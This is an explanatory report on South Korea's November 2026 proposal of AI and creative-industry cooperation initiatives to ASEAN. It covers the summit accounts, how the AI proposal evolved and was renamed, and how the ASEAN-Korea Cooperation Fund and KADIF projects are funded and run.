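# South Korea's November 2026 pledge to expand AI cooperation with ASEAN

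## What did Lee pledge in Manila, and to whom?

On 16 November 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung proposed two new cooperation programmes to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of 11 states. One is the ASEAN-ROK AI Companionship Initiative. The other, for fields such as film, music and games, is the ASEAN-ROK Cultural and Creative Industries Initiative. ROK stands for Republic of Korea, South Korea's official name. Lee made both proposals in his opening speech at the 27th Korea-ASEAN summit, held at the Philippine International Convention Center in Manila. He said Korea would take the lead in ensuring that "everyone benefits from advances in AI technology" (Yi, 2026, *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN*, Korea Times).

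Most accounts of the summit come from the Korean government or the Korean press. The other leaders answered Lee in private, and the fullest summary of their answers is also Korean. The Philippine and Vietnamese sides gave their own versions, which only partly overlap with the Korean one.

### ASEAN and its partnership with South Korea

ASEAN dates from 1967. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) lists its members as Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and Timor-Leste, which joined in October 2025. They decide by consensus, so a common text passes only when no government objects. A proposal to ASEAN is therefore addressed to 11 countries, ranging from Singapore, one of the richest in the world, to Myanmar, which is in the middle of an armed conflict.

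ASEAN's chair rotates every year. The Philippines held it in 2026, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. handed it to Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, at the close of the Manila meetings. Any follow-up in 2027 to Lee's proposals will therefore take place under Singapore's chairmanship, whose theme, Xinhua reported, is "deeper integration, wider partnerships".

ASEAN members hold meetings with outside partners alongside their own summit. In October 2025 these partners included the United States, Japan, India, China, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, according to PTV News' *PBBM caps 47th ASEAN Summit participation; looks forward to successful 2026 chairship*. South Korea's meeting is one of many held over two or three days, and the other partners bring proposals too.

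South Korea has had formal dialogue relations with ASEAN since 1989. In October 2024, ASEAN raised South Korea to Comprehensive Strategic Partner, the highest rank it gives to an outside country and one that China, the United States and Japan already held. Korea had asked for the upgrade, and *Intervention of President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. for the 25th ASEAN-ROK Summit* recalls that ASEAN had welcomed Korea's wish a year before the summit. Lee inherited the partnership from his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, who attended that summit.

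Two-way trade between South Korea and ASEAN came to $226.1 billion in 2025, and Korean direct investment in the region to $8.97 billion, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Thủ tướng Lê Minh Hưng* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese government's online newspaper. The report ranks Korea as ASEAN's sixth-largest trading partner. The chairman's statement from the previous year's summit (ASEAN, 2025) put trade at $208.2 billion and Korea in fifth place. If the two sets of figures are comparable, trade grew by almost 9 per cent while Korea fell one place.

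Lee took office in June 2025 and attended his first Korea-ASEAN summit that October, in Kuala Lumpur. There he gave the initials of the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership (CSP) a second meaning. The presidential office (대한민국 대통령실) explained in *한-아세안 정상회의 성과가 APEC에서도 이어지길 바라며* (2025) that Korea would be a *contributor* that helps people fulfil their hopes, a *springboard* for economies to grow and innovate, and a *partner* in keeping the region peaceful and stable. The first role covers exchanges between people, the second economic cooperation, and the third joint responses to security threats. Korean officials call this programme the CSP vision.

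The partnership, a status both sides agreed on, shares its initials with the CSP vision, Lee's own plan for giving it substance. In the 2025 chairman's statement, the leaders reaffirmed the partnership and welcomed the Plan of Action 2026-2030, the agreed list of what the two sides intend to do together over five years. The CSP vision and its three roles do not appear anywhere in ASEAN's 44-paragraph text, although Lee had presented them at that meeting.

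### The opening speech

It was Lee's second appearance at the summit, and it came at a bad time for the region's economies. The war involving the United States and Iran had disrupted energy supplies and trade routes (Ji, 2026, *In more uncertain world, greater need for Korea-ASEAN solidarity, Lee says*, Korea Herald). Much of the speech was about solidarity in uncertain times, and a small part was about AI.

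Lee first reviewed the year since Kuala Lumpur. He told the leaders that the CSP vision had begun to come true step by step, and cited a first joint project between Korean and ASEAN police, coast guard training, and the start of talks to upgrade the Korea-ASEAN free trade agreement. He then introduced the two initiatives, including the AI proposal, as "building on these achievements", in Yi's translation.

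The promise was broad, and in the passages that the Korean press quoted, Lee did not say whether "everyone" meant all 11 member states, the poorer people within them, or Koreans as well. The purpose had sounded narrower four days earlier, when 최 (2026) previewed the trip for a Seoul technology newspaper in *李, 16~19일 필리핀·中 순방…아세안·APEC서 경제·평화 외교 재시동*. According to that article, cooperation in AI and culture was meant to widen the base from which Korean companies expand abroad. The two aims can go together, since a country that learns AI with Korean help may also buy Korean products. They would diverge where the members that most need help have the least to spend.

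Lee also declared Korea's firm support for "ASEAN centrality", the principle that the region's diplomacy should run through meetings that ASEAN convenes and chairs, so that its members do not have to side with one of the great powers. He said Korea would back open and inclusive cooperation in line with the ASEAN Outlook on the Indo-Pacific, the bloc's statement of how it wants larger countries to behave in the region. *李, 'AI·문화창조 이니셔티브' 제안…"한-아세안 긴밀히 연대"* (문, 2026) gives the Korean wording, and *President proposes AI partnership, content initiatives to ASEAN* (Theresia, 2026), on the government's English-language website, carries the same pledge. ASEAN's partners routinely make this declaration, which commits Korea to little, but omitting it would have caused offence.

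Lee then turned to ASEAN Community Vision 2045, the bloc's plan for the next two decades, which describes a people-centred, innovative, dynamic and resilient community. "It is the future Korea wants to build together," he said, according to Yi. He offered Korea as a "reliable action partner" in reaching it, in Ji's translation. Several South Korean reports used the Korean phrase, *haengdong pateuneo*, as their headline. An action partner is judged by what it does, so the phrase fits a speech that opened with a list of results.

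Lee thanked the ASEAN states for their part in the search for lasting peace on the Korean Peninsula. IANS's *South Korea's Lee proposes initiative with ASEAN to ensure AI benefits* (2026) reports that he called the bloc "a key partner". South Korean presidents have a practical reason to raise the subject with Southeast Asians. North Korea belongs to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a yearly security meeting that ASEAN runs and one of the few that include both Koreas.

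### The closed session

After the speeches, the leaders continued without the press. The most detailed account of what followed is 장 (2026), *李, "한국, ‘아세안 공동체 비전 2045’ 실현 함께하는 ‘행동파트너’ 되겠다"*, a report for the South Korean agency Asia News. It cites no source, but it refers to "our" CSP vision and "our government", and its photographs come from the presidential office, so it is safest to treat it as that office's version of events.

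According to 장, the ASEAN leaders welcomed the CSP vision, rated the first year's results highly and said they would go on supporting it. They then named what they hoped for from Korea:

- a conclusion to the talks on the free trade agreement;
- closer cooperation on AI and digital transformation, on energy and power grids, and on the cultural and creative industries;
- joint action against transnational crime.

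They also welcomed a special summit in Korea in 2029 for the 40th anniversary of dialogue relations. Lee responded with plans for specific projects under each of the three roles, but 장 does not describe those projects.

The leaders' list includes AI and culture, the fields of Lee's two initiatives. This is encouraging for Seoul, but it is not an endorsement. The account does not name individual leaders, so it is unclear whether all 11 governments asked for help with AI or only two or three. 장 also does not report that anyone welcomed the AI Companionship Initiative itself, and a government might want Korean help with AI in a different form.

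The request about power grids was an old one. ASEAN wants to connect its members' electricity networks by 2045. In the 2025 statement, the leaders had already encouraged Korea to work with them on grid technology, including AI applications, and welcomed a Korean proposal for a joint study of what Korea could contribute. The subject came up again, which suggests that ASEAN's interest is steady. Judging by their titles, Lee's two new initiatives do not address it.

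Plans for the 2029 summit seem to have advanced over the year. In October 2025 the Korean presidential office announced that Lee had proposed the summit, but the chairman's statement of the same week recorded only that Korea had "expressed its intention" to host one. If 장's account is right, the leaders have since gone from taking note of the plan to welcoming it.

Lee explained his policy of peaceful coexistence with North Korea and asked for continued backing. The leaders, 장 writes, affirmed their unwavering support. In the 2025 statement, the leaders supported Seoul's efforts to resume dialogue, but in the same paragraph they expressed "grave concern" over North Korean missile launches and called for full compliance with United Nations Security Council resolutions. The leaders in Manila may also have said more than 장's summary includes.

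### Accounts from the ASEAN side

The chairman's statement, which records what the leaders agreed at each such summit, would be the natural document to compare with the Korean account. ASEAN's 2025 statement is dated the day of the meeting. No statement from the Manila summit had been found by early December 2026, though one may well exist, since such texts can take months to become easy to find. Until it is found, the only accounts from the ASEAN side are those of individual governments and their national press.

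Marcos, the summit's host and chair, tied AI to the Plan of Action 2026-2030, which he described as "recognizing the vital role of artificial intelligence in advancing digital cooperation", in a passage that also covered maritime safety, energy security, health and vocational training. Ayeng (2026) reported these remarks in *Safer, smarter region pushed at Korea summit* for the Daily Tribune, a Manila newspaper. The quoted remarks do not mention Lee's AI initiative. Marcos may have prepared them before he heard the proposal, and as a chair speaking for 11 governments, he had reason to keep to a text they had all accepted.

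The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ gives a fuller account. It reported that the two sides drew up and carried out 138 cooperation projects and activities in the first year of the Plan of Action. Because that total combines projects with activities, it is a poor guide to the size of the cooperation. The newspaper also said that ASEAN countries had received practical help from existing AI programmes, including the Korea-ASEAN Digital Innovation Flagship (KADIF), a set of digital and AI projects, and a competition for AI start-ups.

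The Vietnamese report also said the two sides agreed to speed up the trade talks and aim to largely finish them in 2027. That is firmer than anything in the Korean summary, in which 장 said ASEAN leaders hoped for a conclusion. The leaders also agreed to work together on the opportunities that the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) should create. DEFA is meant to set common rules for digital trade and data flows across the bloc.

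Vietnam's prime minister, Lê Minh Hưng, proposed his own priorities: science and technology as a driver of growth, the green and digital transitions, and a peaceful regional environment, according to Dân trí's *Thủ tướng Lê Minh Hưng đề xuất ba trọng tâm hợp tác* (2026). AI fits under the first two. But Vietnam and the Philippines are only two of ASEAN's 11 members, and what they said in Manila can't be taken as the position of the others.

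### Proposed, welcomed or adopted

The wording of the 2025 summit statement signals different levels of commitment. At the weakest level, the leaders only recorded a Korean intention, as with the 2029 summit. Welcoming a proposal, as they did with the one for a trade academy for ASEAN officials, signals goodwill but leaves the terms open. More firmly, they *agreed* to begin negotiations on the free trade agreement early in 2026, and the first formal round took place, though not until June. They also welcomed the *adoption* of the Plan of Action, which a ministerial meeting had approved in July 2025 and which both sides now treat as the basis of their work.

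Yi, 문 and 장 all describe the AI Companionship Initiative as Lee's proposal, and none of them reports that the summit adopted it. The CSP vision has slightly more standing because the leaders welcomed it, though only Korean sources report that they did. The Plan of Action is the only one of the three that both sides have certainly adopted. Marcos says it covers AI, so Korea could probably start work under it without waiting for ASEAN to approve a new text.

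The next day, 17 November, Lee joined the leaders of ASEAN, China and Japan for the ASEAN Plus Three summit. Yi (2026), *Lee urges stronger ASEAN+3 role as regional shocks spread*, reports that the participants adopted two statements, one on maritime trade and logistics and the other on energy and food security. In his opening speech, Lee recalled the first meeting of Korean, Chinese and Japanese leaders, in Manila in 1999, and looked ahead to the framework's 30th anniversary in 2027. With China and Japan present, he did not use the speech to repeat the offer he had made to ASEAN the day before. Neither Yi's report nor 문 (2026), *李 "'아세안+3' 역할 빛 발할 때…DJ·주룽지·오부치 협력이 교범"*, which quotes him at greater length in Korean, quotes him on AI. The subject may have come up in the discussion, since the Korean government's article on the meeting, Nguyen (2026), *'Korea to play bigger role in shaping ASEAN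 Plus Three's future'*, has artificial intelligence among its keywords.

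## What are the two initiatives that Lee proposed?

Lee's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, introduced both initiatives to ASEAN's foreign ministers in Manila on 22 July 2026, four months before Lee presented them as new. In the chair's statement for that round of meetings, the ministers welcomed each proposal by name and described its purpose in one sentence (ASEAN, 2026). ASEAN does not appear to have published a fuller description.

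The initiatives therefore have more official support than the November press reports suggest. ASEAN's foreign ministers welcomed them, though it is unclear whether the leaders did. The ministers also welcomed Lee's CSP vision, so Korean accounts are no longer the only evidence that ASEAN approved of it. Governments often test a proposal with foreign ministers before a leader publicly backs it, and that is probably what happened here.

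Marcos's government hosted the July meeting, so he had probably known of the AI proposal for months when he left it out of the remarks that Ayeng quoted.

### One AI proposal, several names

The AI proposal seems to go back to 2025. Late that year, Lee Jaehyon of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies and Ko Youngkyung of Yonsei University wrote that Korea was proposing a "Korea-ASEAN AI Convergence and Diffusion Initiative". In Korean policy writing, "convergence" usually means building AI into existing industries, and "diffusion" means spreading its use. In *Korea's New ASEAN Policy*, Lee and Ko (2025) wrote that the two sides would choose priority sectors, develop AI services for them together and put those services to use. The work would build on KADIF, the set of digital projects already under way.

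Their article gives the clearest statement of purpose for any version of the programme. The aim was an AI ecosystem offering "an alternative to models dominated by major powers", with services fitted to local needs instead of "adopted wholesale" from abroad. "Models" could mean the trained systems behind chatbots or ways of organising an AI industry. Under the first reading, Korea and ASEAN would need to train or adapt systems of their own. The second is less demanding, because a clinic could run a jointly designed service on an American or Chinese model. Lee and Ko do not give an example of a service or name the priority sectors.

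Lee and Ko name one condition, which is that services developed across several countries need data from those countries. They expect DEFA's rules on data flows and data protection to provide the foundation for sharing it.

The two scholars are not officials, but they write sympathetically about the government's policy and apparently know it well. Official texts from 2025 are vaguer. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned "spreading AI technology" in its English summary of the foreign ministers' meeting that July, which may refer to the same idea. The presidential office (대한민국 대통령실) included targets for trade and travel in its highlights of Lee's first ASEAN summit in October 2025, but no AI programme.

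By July 2026 the proposal had a new name, though sources differed on its wording. Bernama's *South Korea, ASEAN Seek To Deepen Partnership, Expand Cooperation In AI, Culture* (2026), a report by the South Korean agency Yonhap that Malaysia's news agency carried, calls it the "Korea-ASEAN AI Partnership Initiative". ASEAN's statement of the same day calls it the "ASEAN-ROK AI Companionship Initiative", the name Lee used in November. Cho also spoke of an "AI companionship initiative" at the meeting, according to Bernama's *Asia-Pacific Foreign Ministers Highlight Global Challenges At ASEAN Meeting In Manila* (2026).

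The two English names almost certainly refer to the same proposal, and "Companionship" is the official version. The difference comes from the Korean name, which 문 gives as *Han-Asean AI donghaeng inisyeotibeu* (한-아세안 AI 동행 이니셔티브). *Donghaeng* means traveling together as companions, so "companionship" is the literal translation, but "partnership" is more natural English in a diplomatic text. In November, *President proposes AI partnership, content initiatives to ASEAN*, on the Korean government's English-language website, described the initiative from Lee's speech as an "AI partnership".

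No source states that the Companionship Initiative replaced the 2025 Convergence and Diffusion Initiative. It seems most likely that officials reworked and renamed a single plan, since both initiatives come from the same government, address the same partner and aim to build an AI ecosystem, and Seoul would have little reason to run them side by side. Lee and Ko had ended their article by arguing that relations with ASEAN needed "no new slogans or grand rebranding".

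If it is the same plan, its stated purpose has changed. In July the ministers wrote that the initiative would help ASEAN in "solving societal challenges through AI and building a sustainable AI ecosystem". The societal challenges resemble the priority sectors of 2025, but the text no longer mentions an alternative to the major powers. There is an obvious diplomatic reason for the omission, although no official has given one. The United States and China are both partners of ASEAN, the United States is South Korea's ally, and several ASEAN members avoid appearing to take sides. The idea may survive in the projects themselves, but a government that bought Korean AI because of the 2025 description would find nothing in the 2026 text that promises independence from American or Chinese systems.

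### What the AI initiative might do

In July, the Korean foreign ministry said the initiative would build AI ecosystems, promote research and the training of specialists, and support the safe use of AI. According to the Yonhap report in Bernama, all three strands would draw on Seoul's "full-stack AI capabilities", meaning its ability to supply every layer of AI from chips and data centres to models and applications. The ministry's outline gives no more detail, so the discussion of each strand below is inferred, mostly from what Korea already does.

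#### AI ecosystems

An AI ecosystem is, loosely, everything a country needs to build and use AI for itself, including computing power, data, engineers, companies and paying customers. In their paragraph on the initiative, the ministers mentioned one physical asset, the recently opened ASEAN-Korea High Performance Computing Facility in Jakarta. High-performance computing links many processors to work on one large problem, such as forecasting the weather or training an AI model. The facility was already running when Lee proposed the initiative to the leaders, so it is not a result of the initiative. But the initiative could give researchers from the other ten member states time on its machines, or pay teams to develop services there.

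Korea could also supply whole data centres. Two days before the July meeting, 오 (2026), in *정부, 개도국에 'AI 통째 수출'…유상 ODA에 K-AI 패키지 얹는다*, reported that the Korean government was planning a "K-AI package" for developing countries. The package would combine AI applications with AI data centres, build Korean technology and components into the recipient's infrastructure, and be financed by Korean aid loans. No source connects it with the ASEAN initiative, but it would be a ready-made way to deliver "full-stack" AI to the poorer member states. Singapore and Brunei are too rich to qualify for development aid, so the initiative would have to offer them something else, perhaps joint research or ordinary business.

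The headline of 오's article describes the package as exporting AI *tongjjae* ("whole" or "in one piece"). By contrast, Lee and Ko had promised a few months earlier that Southeast Asians would help develop the AI and would not have to adopt it wholesale. A country that borrows to buy a Korean data centre with Korean applications changes its supplier, but whether it gains more control depends on unpublished terms, such as who can run the system, who holds the data, and whether local firms may build on it.

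Lee's remarks fit better with loans and investment than with grants. At the G7 summit in Évian on 16 June 2026, he called for a "Global AI Basic Society", in which all countries would share the gains from AI, and warned that a gap in technology must not become a gap in growth. He also wanted aid to encourage investment and self-reliance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Attends G7, Calls for All Nations to Share AI Benefits* (2026). In Manila he made a similar appeal to the region, promising that everyone would benefit from AI. If the same view of aid applies to ASEAN, public money would pay for the early stages and companies would be expected to invest afterwards.

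#### Research and talent

Research and training may be the easiest part to start, because Korea has run courses and exchanges for Southeast Asians for years. Lee and Ko mention a Korea-ASEAN Digital Academy, which works with local institutions to train specialists and runs until 2029, and an AI festival for young people held in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025. In July the ministers commended a joint workshop and an award in science, technology and innovation. The initiative could add AI courses to the academy, fund joint research teams or reserve scholarships for AI students.

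Lee and Ko write approvingly that expanded scholarships, especially in science and engineering, help Southeast Asian students move from study into work in Korea. This benefits the students and their Korean employers, but it does less to help Laos or Cambodia build an AI ecosystem, because they would lose some of the few people able to build one. Training students in the region, with the academy's local partners, would avoid much of this problem.

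#### Safe use

Safe use is the vaguest of the three. The Korean ministry could mean testing AI systems before a government adopts them, advising officials who write AI rules, or protecting people against fraud that uses cloned voices and faked videos. The July statement covers online scams and cyber security in a separate paragraph, under separate projects. Its sentence on the AI initiative doesn't mention safety, so the ministry's account is the only evidence that the initiative includes it. The ministry spoke of the safe *use* of AI, which suggests help for those who deploy AI more than research into how developers should build it.

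### Co-development or supply

Thailand coordinates ASEAN's relations with South Korea from 2024 to 2027, and its foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, chaired the July meeting with Cho and delivered ASEAN's common statement. The meeting summary, *Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs co-chairs the ASEAN Post-Ministerial* (Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), mentions neither initiative but reports that the ministers stressed cooperation in AI and other technology "through co-creation and co-development".

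That is close to what Lee and Ko described in 2025, but differs from Seoul's account, which emphasised Korean capabilities. The two can be reconciled, since Korea could supply the chips and computing power while engineers in Bangkok or Hanoi design the services. The Korean name would suit that arrangement, because people who go the same way together are at least nominally equals. But each side emphasised what it would like from the other, with Seoul describing what it has to offer and Bangkok describing a share in the development work. The first joint project will show which side prevailed, for instance by who writes its specifications and who owns the result.

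### The Cultural and Creative Industries Initiative

The cultural and creative industries earn money from creative work, such as film, music, games, comics and design. Cho introduced the initiative alongside the AI proposal in July. ASEAN's ministers welcomed it as a way to make these industries "a key area of cooperation for promoting shared prosperity and mutual understanding". Yonhap did not report that the Korean ministry had divided the initiative into strands.

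In November, Lee added an emphasis on young people, saying that Korea would take the lead so that the "cultural creativity of ASEAN's young people leads to new opportunities", in Yi's translation. He was describing Southeast Asians as makers of culture, whereas Korea's best-known cultural exports reach the region as finished products. He did not say what the opportunities would be, but they could be jobs in Southeast Asian studios, training in Korea, or openings for Korean entertainment companies to recruit abroad.

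Unlike the AI programme, the culture initiative can use institutions that have worked in the field for years. Lee and Ko reported in 2025 that Korea planned to strengthen two of them, the Korea-ASEAN Centre in Seoul and the ASEAN Culture House in Busan. The Seoul centre also promotes trade and investment, so it has contacts in both business and the arts. The July statement adds an ASEAN cultural centre in Bangkok and another due to open in Manila.

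ROUND, a joint music festival, and FLY, a programme for Southeast Asian and Korean film-makers, come up repeatedly. The ministers praised both in July, just before discussing the cultural work plans and then the new initiative. Both projects predate the initiative, since South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already called them signature projects in 2025. They could still become part of it, and relabelling existing work would be the quickest way to give it some content.

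To help young people earn a living from creative work, however, the initiative would have to go beyond a festival and deal with money, contracts and ownership. Lee has tried something similar with Indonesia. After he met its president, Prabowo Subianto, around the start of November 2025, the two governments agreed to pursue joint ventures in the cultural and creative industries, according to the presidential office (대한민국 대통령실) in *아세안의 중심 인도네시아와 지속 가능한 번영의 길을 걷겠습니다* (2025). In a joint venture, partners from both countries put in capital and share the profits. Extending that to ASEAN's 11 members would be harder because their film, music and game businesses are very different, and Korea might do better to offer a common framework that interested members could join.

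The Korean government already treats culture and AI as one field at home. On the day of the July meeting, Lee Kyung-min (2026) reported in *Korea bets $108 mil. on AI to fuel next wave of K-culture* that officials were backing a 150 billion won ($108 million) fund for AI-assisted content and intellectual property, the legal rights to characters, songs and stories. Although the fund is for Korea rather than ASEAN, it indicates where Korean officials expect profits to come from. A comic that becomes a game and then a television series pays its owner three times, so a young Vietnamese artist who sells the rights to a Korean company early may see little of the money.

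최's preview of the trip included a commercial aim, so it is fair to ask Seoul who keeps the rights. Co-productions with shared rights would serve both Korean companies and young Southeast Asian artists.

### What has been published

This is the public record on the two initiatives as of early December 2026. "Not found" does not mean that no such document exists, since a ministry may have released one in Korean with little notice or may have an unpublished draft.

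| | AI Companionship Initiative | Cultural and Creative Industries Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Official name | Published in July 2026 | Published in July 2026 |
| Purpose | One sentence in ASEAN's July statement | One sentence in ASEAN's July statement |
| Areas of work | Three, in the Korean ministry's July outline | Not found |
| Budget | Not found | Not found |
| Timetable | Not found | Not found |
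| Lead agency | Not found | Not found |
| First projects | Not found | Not found |

The lack of a lead agency matters because neither the foreign ministry, which introduced the initiatives, nor the president, who announced them, would normally run an AI laboratory or a film fund. The science and culture ministries are the obvious candidates on the Korean side. In their July statement, the ministers placed the AI initiative in a paragraph about science, technology and innovation. This weakly suggests that ASEAN's science officials, rather than its digital ministries, would lead it for ASEAN, though the drafters may have put it there only for convenience.

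Seoul does publish figures and details once it has settled them. Lee and Ko reported in 2025 that Korea was putting $4 million into the second phase of its cyber security work with ASEAN. Cho's other two proposals in July, a project against online scams and a maritime safety academy, have moved faster than the AI and culture initiatives. In July the ministers were still awaiting the start of the scam project. In November, Yi described the project's working-group meetings, visits to national anti-scam centres and training. Yi also listed the subjects the academy teaches coast guards.

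The comparison with police cooperation is a little unfair to the culture initiative, because Lee had already proposed police cooperation at the 2025 summit, while there is no trace of the culture initiative before 2026. But if the AI programme is the one that Lee and Ko described, it is about as old as police cooperation, and after a year it has a new name and three broad areas of work but no announced project.

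## How are joint AI projects funded and run, and which exist already?

South Korea and ASEAN already run three AI projects together: a supercomputer in Jakarta, a set of training academies and a yearly contest for start-ups. All three belong to KADIF, which the government of Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced in September 2023. Korea pays for them through the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund (AKCF). The supercomputer opened two years and nine months after the KADIF announcement. At the same pace, equipment provided under Lee's AI Companionship Initiative would start operating in August 2029.

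### AI in the Plan of Action

A joint project normally starts from a line in the Plan of Action 2026-2030. Five action lines in ASEAN's full text of the plan mention AI. The broadest is to "promote cooperation in science, technology, innovation, Artificial Intelligence (AI), creative industry" and six other fields through training, joint research, technology transfer and commercialisation. Others cover AI for small businesses, AI tools for customs officers, and discussion of AI among people who work on intellectual property. The most specific line, on digital cooperation, lists five projects, three "ongoing" and two "under review".

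The plan's AI lines don't oblige any government to spend a given sum or finish by a given date, so a government that did nothing about AI before 2030 would not breach the plan. In the preamble, the two sides "endeavour to pursue cooperation" in accordance with each country's own laws and policies, and the AI lines use similar verbs: promote, encourage, further develop. The plan uses firmer verbs elsewhere, such as "launch" for a trade exhibition and "implement" for projects on cross-border payments. A line on connectivity, which covers digital innovation among other areas, includes "provide technical and financial support" but gives no amount.

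The plan has more force as a condition for funding. The ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund's *AKCF Call for Project Proposals 2025* (2025) required applicants to show that their project would help carry out the previous Plan of Action and several other joint documents. Both of Lee's initiatives should easily meet this requirement, since the broad line on science covers both AI and the creative industries.

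Under the plan's last chapter, ASEAN's specialised bodies and Korean agencies "jointly draw up" the projects. They also carry out a digital work plan, which they renew every year (ASEAN, 2025). Officials in these bodies and agencies decide what a summit proposal will consist of.

### From proposal to payment

The fund's 2025 call sets out the whole route, with dates. The organisers warned that the timetable could change.

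| Stage | Who acts | Dates in the 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A ministry, public agency, university or non-profit body from ASEAN or Korea | 11 December 2024 to 31 January 2025 |
| Screening | The fund's management team, with Korea's mission to ASEAN and its foreign ministry | February |
| Revision | The applicant | March and April |
| Preliminary endorsement | A review committee of the Korean foreign ministry, with outside experts | April to June |
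| ASEAN approval | The ASEAN Secretariat, then the Committee of Permanent Representatives | July to October |
| Final endorsement | The Korean foreign ministry | November |
| Payment and start | The management team and the applicant | December |

Korea therefore examines a proposal three times and ASEAN once. The Korean foreign ministry can stop a project before any ASEAN body has seen it, and the fund's managers may ask the applicant to cut the budget during revision. ASEAN's review takes the longest. The Committee of Permanent Representatives, made up of the member states' ambassadors to ASEAN in Jakarta, makes the bloc's final decision. Its approval takes at least 88 working days, or 96 if the project covers several policy fields, as a hospital AI project probably would.

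Individuals and companies cannot propose or run projects, but Korean AI firms can profit as suppliers. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), the state institute behind the Jakarta supercomputer, expects that project to expand the market for Korean AI chips.

Projects should also involve Korea and all ASEAN members, unless they come under a separate programme for the bloc's poorer countries. This rule keeps the fund from favouring a few countries, but it also means a budget of a few million dollars must cover the whole region.

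Most applications to the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund fail. The fund received 49 new proposals and concept notes in 2023, and 36 had been rejected or withdrawn by the end of the year, according to its *2023 Annual Report*. Six had been sent back for revision and seven were still under review. None of the 49 had been approved, so the seven projects the fund approved that year must have come from earlier rounds. A proposal backed by a president will presumably do better than most, but it still needs ASEAN's consent.

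The fund's schedule is awkward for Lee's AI initiative. The 2026 call closed on 15 February, according to the grant-listing website fundsforNGOs. If the next round follows the same schedule, a project that applies this winter would receive its first money around December 2027, probably after the next Korea-ASEAN summit. The fund also has a "Special Track" for urgent or emerging regional issues, which may be quicker.

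Korea could also use other money, since the Plan of Action allows for "other available funding sources". It has two smaller funds, one for the Mekong countries and one for a group of neighbouring areas in Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. Korean ministries and the state aid agency also finance projects with single countries. These projects need the agreement of one government instead of 11, but they are bilateral aid, even if Korea presents them as cooperation with ASEAN.

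### Reporting and ownership

Once the money arrives, the body that proposed the project is responsible for it, even if it hires another organisation to do the work. An older edition of the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund's *ASEAN-ROK Cooperation Fund Manual* required a report every year and another within 60 days of completion. It also required multi-year projects to have a way of checking progress, such as a steering committee or a mid-term review. The management team monitors each project and may send observers to its main events.

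The accounts are checked more closely than the results. According to the annual report, the fund's finance officer and then the ASEAN Secretariat check each project's spending, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers audits the Secretariat every year. The management team also briefs the permanent representatives, and *AKCF Briefing for CPR Highlights Achievements and Future Priorities* (2025) describes one such briefing. The Plan of Action calls for a progress report to each Korea-ASEAN summit. These procedures can establish that a course took place and what it cost, but an auditor of accounts has no reason to check whether the students found work.

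Under the manual, ASEAN owns everything a fund-financed project produces, "movable or immovable". Seoul has not said who will own what the AI Companionship Initiative produces, but if Korea pays for the initiative through the fund, the software and equipment should belong to ASEAN. The rule may have changed, because the fund updated its manual in December 2025 and officials presented the new edition at the ASEAN Secretariat the following month (Permanent Mission of Thailand to ASEAN, 2026).

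### The size of the fund

Lee and Ko reported in 2025 that the fund had provided about $230 million for 450 projects since 1990. That is roughly half a million dollars per project. The fund counted 456 projects worth $174 million at the end of 2023, so Lee and Ko's figure of 450 is evidently rounded or slightly out of date.

Korea's yearly contribution started at $1 million. It reached $7 million in 2015, doubled in 2019, and stood at $20 million in 2023. Korea's ambassador to ASEAN expected $28 million for 2024, and Yoon had promised $32 million a year by 2027. We found no figure for 2026, but the contribution should be around $30 million if Seoul has kept to Yoon's plan.

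There is some reason to doubt that it has. The Korean foreign ministry's 2026 budget fell by about 660 billion won, its largest cut ever, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Budget Hit by 'Kim Keon-hee ODA' Scandal* (2025). The newspaper attributed much of the cut to reduced aid for Cambodia, which had become part of a scandal around Yoon's wife. It did not report what happened to the ASEAN fund.

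Korea's total aid is growing again. The government has proposed 6.3 trillion won ($4.6 billion) for 2027, up 871 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Korea proposes 2027 ODA budget at $4.6 billion* (2026). Even at $32 million, the fund's yearly income would equal only 0.7 per cent of that. Korea could afford a large AI programme in Southeast Asia, but most of the money would have to come from outside this fund.

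### KADIF, the main digital programme

KADIF consists of five projects with a combined budget of $30 million over five years. Lee Jang-keun (2024), then Korea's ambassador to ASEAN, listed them in *ASEAN-Korea Comprehensive Strategic Partnership and the Role of the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund*, an article for ASEAN's magazine. Korea's science ministry promotes the programme, a fund controlled by the foreign ministry pays for it, and state agencies carry out the projects.

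| Project | Budget | Run by | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supercomputer in Jakarta | $10 million | KISTI, with an Indonesian partner | Opened June 2026 |
| Korea-ASEAN Digital Academy | $4.5 million | National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) | Open in four countries, July 2026 |
| AI development and start-up competition | $2.19 million | NIPA | Held in Kuala Lumpur, November 2025 |
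| Shared data ecosystem | Not found | Not found | Under review, July 2025 |
| AI for decarbonisation and digital health | Not found | Not found | Under review, July 2025 |

#### The supercomputer

The largest project is the computing facility that ASEAN's foreign ministers mentioned in July. It opened on 18 June 2026 at Indonesia's National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN) in Jakarta. According to KISTI (2026), it runs at 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 quadrillion calculations per second. The project runs from September 2024 to 2028 and also includes an information service for researchers and training for 160 specialists in high-performance computing and AI.

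KISTI argues for the Jakarta supercomputer on the grounds that most ASEAN countries, apart from Thailand and Singapore, lack such machines, and in particular the processors that AI work requires. A university in Laos or Cambodia could benefit from time on it. ASEAN (2026) reports that the Jakarta machine has entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

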